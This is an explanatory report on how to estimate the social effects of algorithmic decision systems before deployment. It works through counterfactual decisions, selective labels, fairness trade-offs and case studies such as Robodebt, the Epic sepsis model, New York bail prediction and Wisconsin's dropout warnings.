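# Measuring the societal effects of AI systems before they are used in public policy and corporate decisions

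## What does it mean to measure an AI system's social effects in advance?

Governments and companies use software to help decide whom to investigate, hire, detain, treat or pay. These decision systems score people, rank them or recommend what to do about them, and they range from short statistical formulas to large language models. A system's social effects are the differences it makes to people's lives, and to the institutions and markets they depend on, compared with what would have happened without it. Measuring those effects in advance means estimating them while the system affects few people or none.

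Testing whether the software works is only part of measuring an AI system's social effects in advance, because those effects depend on what an official or a manager does with its predictions. Accurate predictions can leave people's lives unchanged, and even bad predictions can do no harm if nobody acts on them.

### From personal data to outcome

For example, a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency holds data about her earnings, household, past claims and changes of address. A model built from old claims uses this data to give her a risk score of 0.31, the estimated probability that an investigation would find an overpayment. The agency's cut-off is 0.25, so the software labels her "high risk". A caseworker sees the label and decides whether to pay her, ask for bank statements, or hold the money back and investigate. She is affected only after the caseworker decides. She may get the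 benefit on time, fall behind with the rent while the investigation runs, or be found ineligible.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write this chain in symbols. X is the personal data, R(X) the score, Ŷ the category, D the decision and Y the outcome. A threshold t often sets the category, so that Ŷ = 1 if R(X) is greater than t. They add Z for the policy in force, with Z = 0 for the old way of working and Z = 1 for work with the system. In their scheme, the score affects the outcome only through the category and the decision.

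It follows that a system can change outcomes only by changing decisions. Write D(0) for what the caseworker would do about this claim without the system, D(1) for what the same caseworker would do with it, and Y(d) for the outcome that follows decision d. The effect of the system on the claimant is then

Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)),

and this is zero whenever the two decisions are the same. Suppose the agency has the staff to investigate 100 of every 1,000 claims. Caseworkers used to pick the 100 by experience, now they pick the 100 with the highest scores, and 70 claims appear on both lists. The system has changed the decision in 60 cases: 30 people newly face an investigation and 30 no longer do. The other 940 get the treatment they would have had anyway, however accurate their scores. Whatever good or harm the system does to claimants, it does to those 60.

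This holds only if "decision" is defined broadly enough to include a letter demanding payslips or a week's delay. Some people may also react to decisions they expect, by not claiming a benefit because they have heard about the software.

### Outcomes, proxies and the right comparison

An outcome is the result one ultimately cares about. In a benefits system, it is that people who qualify get the right amount on time and others do not get it. Agencies rarely record this, but they do record the overpayments their investigators find. Those records are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. A proxy can differ from the outcome. An investigator may assert a debt that does not exist, and overpayments that nobody looked for are missing from the records, a gap in past data that researchers call selective labels. Other fields also use proxies. Lenders use default within two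 years, and homelessness services in the United States have measured "vulnerability" by the chance of becoming homeless again within two years. A proxy can also stop tracking its outcome once people start to act on the proxy.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe it for a single claim, because the agency handles each claim either with the system or without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The usual solution is to compare the average results of two groups that are alike except that the system informs decisions about only one of them.

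Without the system, something else almost always does the job. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) advises evaluators to define what the world without the product looks like, and notes that it may include a human teacher, a simpler chatbot or a paper process. In a benefits office, it includes caseworkers who misread payslips, get tired and treat similar claims differently. A system that gets 8% of claims wrong is therefore an improvement if the existing process gets 12% wrong, but a step back if that process gets 4% wrong. Perfection is the wrong standard because it would rule out useful systems and let an agency excuse a bad one on the ground that nothing is perfect.

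Comparing error rates is not enough, because software can handle far more cases than the staff it replaces. The same rate may therefore produce many more wrong decisions, and the errors may affect different people. The existing process is also just the minimum comparison. The same money might do more good if the agency spent it on extra caseworkers or a simpler benefit, and Raji and colleagues urge organisations to consider such alternatives before they refine their targeting.

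In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials made the comparison and went ahead regardless. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated system to look for overpaid social security. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lived on benefits with no earnings in the second, averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, which made 13 truthful reports of zero income look false. The system used only arithmetic, not machine learning, but the chain from data to outcome is the same.

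Before the scheme, officials had seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. In 2014 the department found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, and manual calculations contain mistakes too. But the analysis compared averaging directly with the existing process, cost little, and was done before launch. A lower error rate would not have made the scheme lawful, since the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging.

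### Four levels of effect

The most visible effects are on the people being decided about. Under Robodebt, people received demands for money they might not have owed. A job applicant whom hiring software ranks low gets no interview and probably never learns why.

Effects on groups show up only when someone looks at the individual cases together. The Federal Court pointed out that income averaging worked tolerably for people with a steady wage but failed those in casual, part-time or intermittent work. An employer's software can also disadvantage a group. If a firm has mostly hired men, a model trained on its past hires may rank women lower, even though each rejection looks unremarkable on its own.

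An AI system also affects the organisation that uses it. Robodebt was supposed to save work, but its online component failed, and the department had to bring in many short-term staff to deal with enquiries. A corporate example is the sepsis warning model sold by the software company Epic. In an outside test, it missed most of the patients with sepsis and flagged too many who did not have it. Raji and colleagues report that clinicians came to distrust the model and tired of its alerts. A tool that staff distrust also affects how they treat later warnings, including correct ones.

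Effects on markets or on society as a whole are the hardest to measure. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt added up the government's costs but did not try to quantify the wider costs to the economy and society, which it described as real. Or suppose most large employers in a trade license the same software to rank applicants. An applicant with a low rank then loses access to the trade rather than just one job, and this would not be visible in any single employer's data.

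Most existing measures are taken well below these upper levels. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers, nearly all of them published by 2023. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% how users interact with the output (a measure could count under more than one heading). Few covered interactions across the whole system. In the benefit claim example, most of these measures would assess the score or the category, and far fewer would assess what the caseworker did next or what happened to the claimant.

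### The order in which evidence comes

An agency or company can gather evidence in steps, and each step puts more at stake for the people concerned.

| Step | What the system does | What is at stake for people |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Scores old cases whose results the agency already knows | Privacy, but nobody's treatment changes |
| Shadow test | Scores live cases while staff decide without seeing the scores | Still no change in treatment |
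| Pilot | Informs real decisions for some cases or at some sites | Wrong decisions for a limited number, with the old process available as a fallback |
| Staged rollout | Reaches more people or sites in steps, with a check before each | More people bear each error that a check misses, and reversal gets harder |
| Wide use | Informs decisions about everyone | Errors reach the whole population, and the old process may be gone |

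The safest steps, using past records and running shadow tests, are also the least informative. They produce scores and categories but cannot show D(1), the decision a caseworker would make when shown the score. A pilot is the first step where D(1) can be observed. Even a pilot may not show market-wide effects, because it is too small to affect a whole market.

*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, describes a case where testing before expansion worked. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, a platform that gives students automated feedback on their essays, alongside a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the product. Students with Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests than those without it. The state then extended it to all its schools, and six more Brazilian states have since adopted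 it. But a pilot protects people only if somebody can stop the expansion when the results are bad. Robodebt also began as a pilot, in 2015, and grew in later budgets, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

People who work on AI for poorer countries have arranged the questions in a similar order. The Center for Global Development's playbook, which draws on 30 experts, separates four kinds of evaluation. Model evaluation checks whether the AI system performs as intended, for instance by comparing its answers with at least 30 to 50 expert-approved examples. Product evaluation checks whether people start using the system and continue to use it. User evaluation looks for changes in what they know, feel and do. Impact evaluation measures whether learning, health or income improved compared with what would have happened without the system. Abrol and colleagues, who describe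 an earlier version, advise funders not to demand an impact evaluation too soon, because a product that gives unreliable answers or that nobody uses is unlikely to improve anyone's life.

The scheme suits a maths tutor or a farming chatbot, where the user and the beneficiary are often the same person. It suits a benefits system less well, because the user is the caseworker and the claimant cannot opt out of a bad product. High, steady use is a good sign for a tutor, but in a benefits system it might only mean that caseworkers have stopped questioning the scores.

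### Collingridge's dilemma and the cost of finding out late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the underlying difficulty in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and still easy to change, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but once the harm is obvious, changing the technology takes a lot of time and money. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to alter the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. Today the harms are plain, but so much else depends on the car that it is hard to change. A decision system can become entrenched in the same way, as experienced staff leave and the organisation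 starts to rely on the savings in its budget.

Collingridge thought that early prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open so as not to depend on one. Rolling out a system in stages while the old process keeps running follows this advice closely. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to pay for without some forecast of how serious the mistakes will be. Croy thinks knowledge about most technologies is a matter of degree, so the task is to find out how much one can predict. That seems right for decision systems. A benefits agency has years of records on its claimants and can study what similar software did elsewhere, so it is much better placed to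 predict effects than carmakers were in 1908.

When a system's faults are discovered late, the harm can be very large. The Australian government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in Robodebt debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court. The scheme cost the government an estimated A$971 million and saved A$406 million, according to figures from the Royal Commission's report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out at the *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, on top of refunds and a first settlement of A$112 million. Individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly pursued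 tens of thousands of parents for childcare benefits, partly with a risk model that used nationality as an indicator. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the country's data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

A lack of early knowledge explains little of what went wrong in Australia. Besides the department's own comparison, there was legal advice in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the way of calculating overpayments would not change. The scheme's unfairness was apparent by the beginning of 2017, as the Australian Government acknowledged in its response to the Royal Commission, but the scheme did not end until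 mid-2020.

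## What can past records show before anyone is affected?

An organisation that has handled similar cases for years can test a decision system on those cases before using it. The test measures how well the system's scores match what later happened to people. The test can mislead because past staff decisions determined which results the organisation saw.

### How a test on held-out cases works

The testers start with closed cases. For each one, they need the data as it stood on the day of the decision and the result that followed. They split the cases at random, fit the model on one part and hold back the other. They then use the model to score the held-back cases, apply the cut-off to determine which are flagged, and compare each flag with the known result. They hold cases back because a flexible model can fit the quirks of the cases it was trained on and still do badly on new ones.

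In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a model on past bail decisions in New York City. They fitted the model on 443,751 cases and measured its accuracy on another 110,938. They also set aside 203,338 cases until the final version of the paper, so that they could not tune the model to those cases by trial and error. This last set included the full caseloads of some judges and the last six months of data. That made the test harder, because a model can do well on a random sample from the judges and months it was fitted on and then fail on other judges or later months.

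Every held-out case falls into one of four cells. Suppose a benefits agency tests a model on 1,000 past claims, of which 100 were overpaid:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid (true cases) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Paid correctly | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The flag rate is the share of all people the system flags, here 170 of 1,000, or 17%. Of the 900 people who are not true cases, the system flags 90, so the false positive rate is 10%. Of the 170 flags, those same 90 are wrong, or 53%. The last two figures divide the same 90 people by different totals, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a 10% false positive rate even though most of the system's flags are wrong.

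All these figures change with the cut-off, so researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The bail model scored 0.707, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people can't tell from an AUC whether a model would improve decisions. Even an excellent model could add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, and a weak model could help if judges released people at random.

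### Why measures for different groups conflict

Suppose the agency runs the model on a second group of 1,000 claims, of which 200 were overpaid. The model again catches 80% of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Flag rate | 17% | 24% |
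| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 33% |

A claimant who was paid correctly is equally likely to be flagged in either group. Yet more than half of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with a third in the second, because the groups have different base rates, or shares of claims that were overpaid. To lower the first group's share of wrong flags to 33% while still catching 80 overpaid claims, the agency would have to cut the wrong flags from 90 to 40. The first group's false positive rate would then fall to 4.4%, less than half the rate in the second group.

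Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no cleverer model can escape this. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are right, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the share of true cases that the system misses. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the first group this gives 1/9 × 90/80 × 0.8 = 0.10. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the predictor is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a parallel result for scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of true cases in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 in each group turn out to be true cases. A calibrated score can give both groups the same average among true cases and the same average among everyone else only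 if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the two findings had to go together. (Reoffending in such data usually means a new arrest, which is a proxy for crime.)

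Someone therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, and the choice depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. An agency can equalise false positive rates by using a lower cut-off for one group, but it then flags people in that group at a level of risk that it tolerates in the other. Less accurate predictions can also equalise the rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows this with data on defendants, where ignoring useful information about black defendants equalised the false positive rates only once their scores were barely better than random (AUC 0.57). An auditor who looked only at the false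 positive rates would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

### Selective labels

Testers usually don't know the result of every past case, although the examples so far have assumed they do. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain 300, and 140 of those released (20%) fail to appear in court. If the judges had released everyone, the failure rate would have been 14% (140 of 1,000) if none of the 300 had failed to appear, and 44% (440 of 1,000) if all of them had. The records are consistent with any rate in that range.

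Testing a model on held-out cases can fail to reveal errors caused by missing results, because those cases have the same gap as the ones the model learned from. Kleinberg and colleagues give an invented example in which judges can see gang tattoos, which the court data leave out, and never release a young defendant who has one. The young people in the records of released defendants therefore all lack tattoos. A model that learns from these records will rate young defendants as safer than they are, and its predictions will appear accurate on the held-out cases. The error becomes visible only when a court follows the model and releases young people with tattoos.

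Lenders face the same problem, since they never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite research in which tests on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of both accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Past decisions also distort the results that organisations do observe. If a court starts sending defendants reminders of their hearings, more of them turn up, and a model trained on older cases overstates the risk that they will miss a hearing. Raji and colleagues call forecasts based on such outdated conditions "zombie predictions".

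### Bounds

The most cautious response is to report the whole range, such as the 14% to 44% above. This range requires no assumption about the people whose results are missing, but it is often too wide to be useful. Its width equals the share of missing results, which is 30 percentage points in the bail example. A benefits agency that investigated 100 of 1,000 claims and found 40 overpayments could conclude only that between 4% and 94% of all claims were overpaid.

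If we assume that the detained defendants were on average at least as likely to fail to appear as the released ones, the range for the overall rate narrows to between 20% and 44%. This assumption is plausible if judges have any skill, but the records cannot confirm it. Many methods produce a single number by assuming that the recorded data capture everything that influenced both the decision and the result. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) disputes this assumption, arguing that judges and loan applicants probably act on private information and that ignoring it leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks.

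### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues found a way to recover some of the missing information. Their data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and faced a release decision. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the model predicted that risk. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, which makes its headline figures easy to misread. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

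The first finding did not require guessing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. This did not prove that the judges had misjudged the risk, because they might have been reluctant to jail anyone.

A defendant's judge depends on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week see similar defendants. The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers then took the defendants released by the most lenient judges and jailed them on paper, starting with those the model scored as riskiest, until the release rate matched the stricter group's. They knew the outcome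 for each of these people because a judge had released them all.

The second group's extra detentions cut failures to appear by 9.9%. The same number of extra detentions, made in the model's order, would have cut them by 20.1%. Using that order, the judges could have achieved their 9.9% reduction by detaining an extra 2.8% of defendants instead of 6.6%.

This comparison assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the data leave out. If they were, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the judges' skill would make the model look better than it is. The researchers tested this assumption by training a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. It predicted failures among the stricter judges' released defendants about as well, which is good evidence that the assumption holds.

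The main result has weaker support. In the journal version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimate that releasing people in order of predicted risk could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no more jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. This policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. As a check, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges had detained would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, the gains shrink to roughly 14% fewer failures to appear or 19% less jailing. These improvements are still large, and the lower figures are more defensible for planning.

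The method needs many decision-makers who differ in leniency and cases assigned to them almost at random. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), other researchers have extended it to immigration detention. The method helps little with people whom every judge would detain. For these cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from the experts' agreement, in effect treating a consistent refusal as a bad result. This is reasonable when experts agree because they know something, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, it adds that prejudice to the data.

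### Reweighting past decisions

Another method looks for past cases in which staff happened to do what the new system would recommend, and lets those cases stand in for the rest. Let π(X) be the decision that the new rule would make for a person with data X, and let e(D | X) be the probability that staff made decision D for such a person. The estimated average outcome under the new rule, over n past cases, is

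V = (1/n) × Σ 1[D = π(X)] × Y / e(D | X).

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the old and new decisions agree and 0 if they do not. Dividing by e gives more weight to decisions that staff rarely made. Suppose a new rule would demand bank statements from all 200 claimants who recently moved house, and caseworkers used to ask 40 of them, more or less at random. Then e is 0.2, so each of the 40 counts five times. If 6 of them lost a benefit they were entitled to because they missed the deadline, the estimate for the new rule is 30 out of 200. If caseworkers had asked only 4 claimants, each would count 50 times, and a single such loss would move the estimate from 0 to 50.

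The method therefore needs overlap, which means that staff must have had some chance of making each decision the new rule would make, for every kind of person it would apply to. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists dropping cases with an estimated probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 as one common remedy. This makes the estimate more stable, but *DOLCE* (2025) warns that such remedies typically change the population under study, and the dropped cases may be the ones an agency most wants to know about. If the law bars some defendants from bail, no weighting can show how they would have behaved on release.

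*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested reweighting on rules that treat the highest-scoring people until the budget runs out. Li simulated the past decisions and so could control how closely they matched the new rule. In one set of tests, the basic reweighted estimate failed 8% of the time when the old decisions followed a ranking like the new rule's, and 32% when they departed from it most. Reweighting is thus least reliable for the systems that would change decisions the most.

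Estimating the probabilities was an even bigger problem. The failure rate was 6.3% when Li used the exact probabilities and between 37% and 63% when Li estimated them. An agency normally has to estimate them, because caseworkers do not record how close they came to deciding otherwise. A "doubly robust" version, which combines the weights with a model of the outcomes, was much more reliable. Li also found that using the same records to design and evaluate a rule makes it look better than it is. As with the simpler methods, information missing from the records can bias the answer. If caseworkers asked for bank statements when a claimant sounded evasive on the phone, the 40 people they asked are a poor guide to the other 160.

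### The Epic Sepsis Model

Medical records have fewer gaps of this kind, because hospitals follow most patients whatever the software predicts. Even so, accuracy figures for Epic's sepsis warning model varied greatly depending on who tested it and how. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

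Epic reported an AUC of over 0.80 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Raji and colleagues. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 27,697 of their own hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the AUC there was 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts on 18% of all patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, so for every 1,000 stays the model raised about 180 alerts and caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases.

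Much of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic answered that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms, but that threshold would also have missed even more patients with sepsis. The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results in hospitals with more sepsis cases and more cancer patients.

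Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the figure held up when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old model, which ran unseen in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Because sepsis is rare, most of the new model's alerts were still false. At cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. The cut-off score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

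### What shadow tests add

In 2024, Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, ran a shadow test of the second Epic model, with the scores hidden from staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays from that period. They first evaluated the model in the usual way, with one score per stay, and found an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one.

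But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and nurses have to deal with alerts as they come. The researchers therefore checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct warnings. The same model can look excellent or nearly useless on the same patients depending on how it is tested, and the hour-by-hour figures are closer to what staff would experience.

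Shadow tests also use data as they arrive for current patients or claimants, whereas old records can look more complete than they were on the day. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, when the model could give no reliable warning.

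In a shadow test, nobody acts on the system's scores, so the system can't influence the results used to judge it. Wong and colleagues could not rule out such influence because their hospitals were already using the new model's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could help a patient meet the definition and therefore appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, which suggests the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A shadow test is therefore easiest to run before a system's first launch.

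For a benefits agency, a shadow test can also show how often the system and the caseworkers disagree, and about which claimants. It does not solve the problem of selective labels, because caseworkers still choose which claims to investigate. The agency can fix that by investigating a random sample of the remaining claims, though this takes staff time and inconveniences claimants.

### How people will respond

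Past records cannot show how people will react to a model's scores, so Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that judges would follow the model in every case. The gains would be smaller than estimated if judges overruled good advice, and larger if they overruled only bad advice.

The way a system presents its output can matter as much as the prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that judges face less blame for a mistake if the algorithm advised it. A court could not have found this effect by testing the accuracy of the underlying score on older records, because the judges in those records had no recommendations to share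 the blame.

Some claimants may also stop reporting moves if they hear that a change of address leads to demands for bank statements. Records from before the launch would not show this, because claimants did not yet have that reason to keep quiet.

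## Do accurate predictions lead to better outcomes?

Accurate predictions only sometimes lead to better outcomes. A handful of studies have compared outcomes for similar people whose cases staff decided with or without a predictive score. The results range from a clear rise in university graduation to no measurable improvement in bail decisions, and the accuracy of the predictions explains little of the difference.

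### Why an accurate score may not help

Staff may ignore the score. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, randomly chosen employment caseworkers could consult a tool that suggested the job scheme likely to help each unemployed person most, but they largely ignored it.

Staff may also take a score seriously but have no useful way to act on it. If a school counsellor learns that a student will probably drop out, this helps the student only if the school can offer something that makes dropping out less likely.

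A less obvious problem is that the people at highest risk may not gain the most from help. Suppose a school has one place on a tutoring scheme and two candidates. Tutoring would cut one student's risk of dropping out from 60% to 55%, and the other's from 30% to 10%. Write Y(0) = 1 if a student would drop out without tutoring, and Y(1) = 1 if the student would drop out with it. The school could rank students by either of two quantities:

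- baseline risk: P(Y(0) = 1 | X)
- expected improvement: P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X)

If the school ranks students by baseline risk, the place goes to the student with a 60% risk of dropping out and lowers that risk by 5 percentage points. If it ranks them by expected improvement, the place goes to the student with a 30% risk and lowers that risk by 20 points. With 100 students of each kind and 100 places, the school would prevent about 5 dropouts under the first rule and about 20 under the second. The risk scores in this example are exactly right, so a more accurate risk model would not help.

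Most decision systems still rank people by risk because risk is much easier to estimate than improvement. Past records show what happened to students who got no tutoring, but estimating how much tutoring helps requires comparing similar students with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial. Risk is also a partial guide to improvement, since tutoring can lower a 3% risk of dropping out by at most 3 percentage points. A risk score is therefore better at identifying people who don't need help than at choosing among those who might. Some people would also give priority to the student with a 60% risk, even if another student would gain more, because they think need matters more than the size of the gain. Measurement can't settle that question of values.

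### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has been running since 2012. Each year the state's education department estimates the chance that each public-school student in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time. The model uses more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores and family income. It labels about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk. School staff can see the results on a website, and counsellors mainly use them to decide which new high-school students to look at first.

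*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 students with what happened later. The AUC was 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating at every level, but students with higher scores graduated more often, and a school that works down a list relies on that order.

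The model's ranking of students was less reliable across racial groups. Among students who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, the model gave white students scores of around 0.35 and non-white students scores closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups faced the same risk.

To find out whether the warnings did any good, the researchers used the cut-off between labels. A student who scores just below about 0.755 gets the high-risk label, and one who scores just above it gets the moderate-risk label. Students on either side are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The quantity it estimates is

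τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score at the cut-off],

where Y(high) is 1 if the student would graduate on time with the high-risk label, and Y(moderate) is 1 if the student would do so with the moderate-risk label. In a successful warning system τ is positive, because the label prompts help that makes the warning less likely to come true.

The estimated gain, based on 1,888 students very close to the cut-off, was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimated gain was 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

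Liu and colleagues describe these effects as weak or null, but "unproven" would be more exact. A gain of 5 points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a very large one. The design also compares two labels, rather than Wisconsin with and without the system. If counsellors moved their time from moderate-risk to high-risk students, τ could be positive while the state's graduation rate stayed the same. If they used the numerical scores and ignored the labels, τ could be zero even though the system helped.

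The estimates cover only the districts that logged on at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total, so failure to use the system does not fully explain the result. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help students effectively after a warning. The department advises schools to start with high-risk students, but each school chooses what to do for them.

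Randomised trials of similar systems have also been disappointing. In one that Perdomo and colleagues summarise, 73 schools in three Midwestern states were randomly assigned to adopt a warning system or not. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades, and many had struggled to implement it. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to measure graduation.

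Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They built one model with all available data and another with only facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time. The figure was 68% for the school-level model. The researchers argue that help which adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating on time would do as much good in either group, and that the school-level model is cheaper and easier to explain.

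This argument assumes that help works equally well for every student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. The researchers checked this as far as their data allowed and found no clear sign that the label's effect differed between groups of students, but their estimates were so imprecise that they could have missed a real difference, like the one between the two students in the tutoring example. A school-level model would also overlook struggling students in good schools. Still, the researchers make a strong case that identifying students was never the main difficulty. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and officials can find those schools without a model, but they lack help that reliably works.

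### Georgia State's advising trial

Georgia State University tested an advising programme that combined student data with help from advisers, who were responsible for acting on the data. Liu and colleagues report that the programme raised the graduation rate by a statistically significant 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

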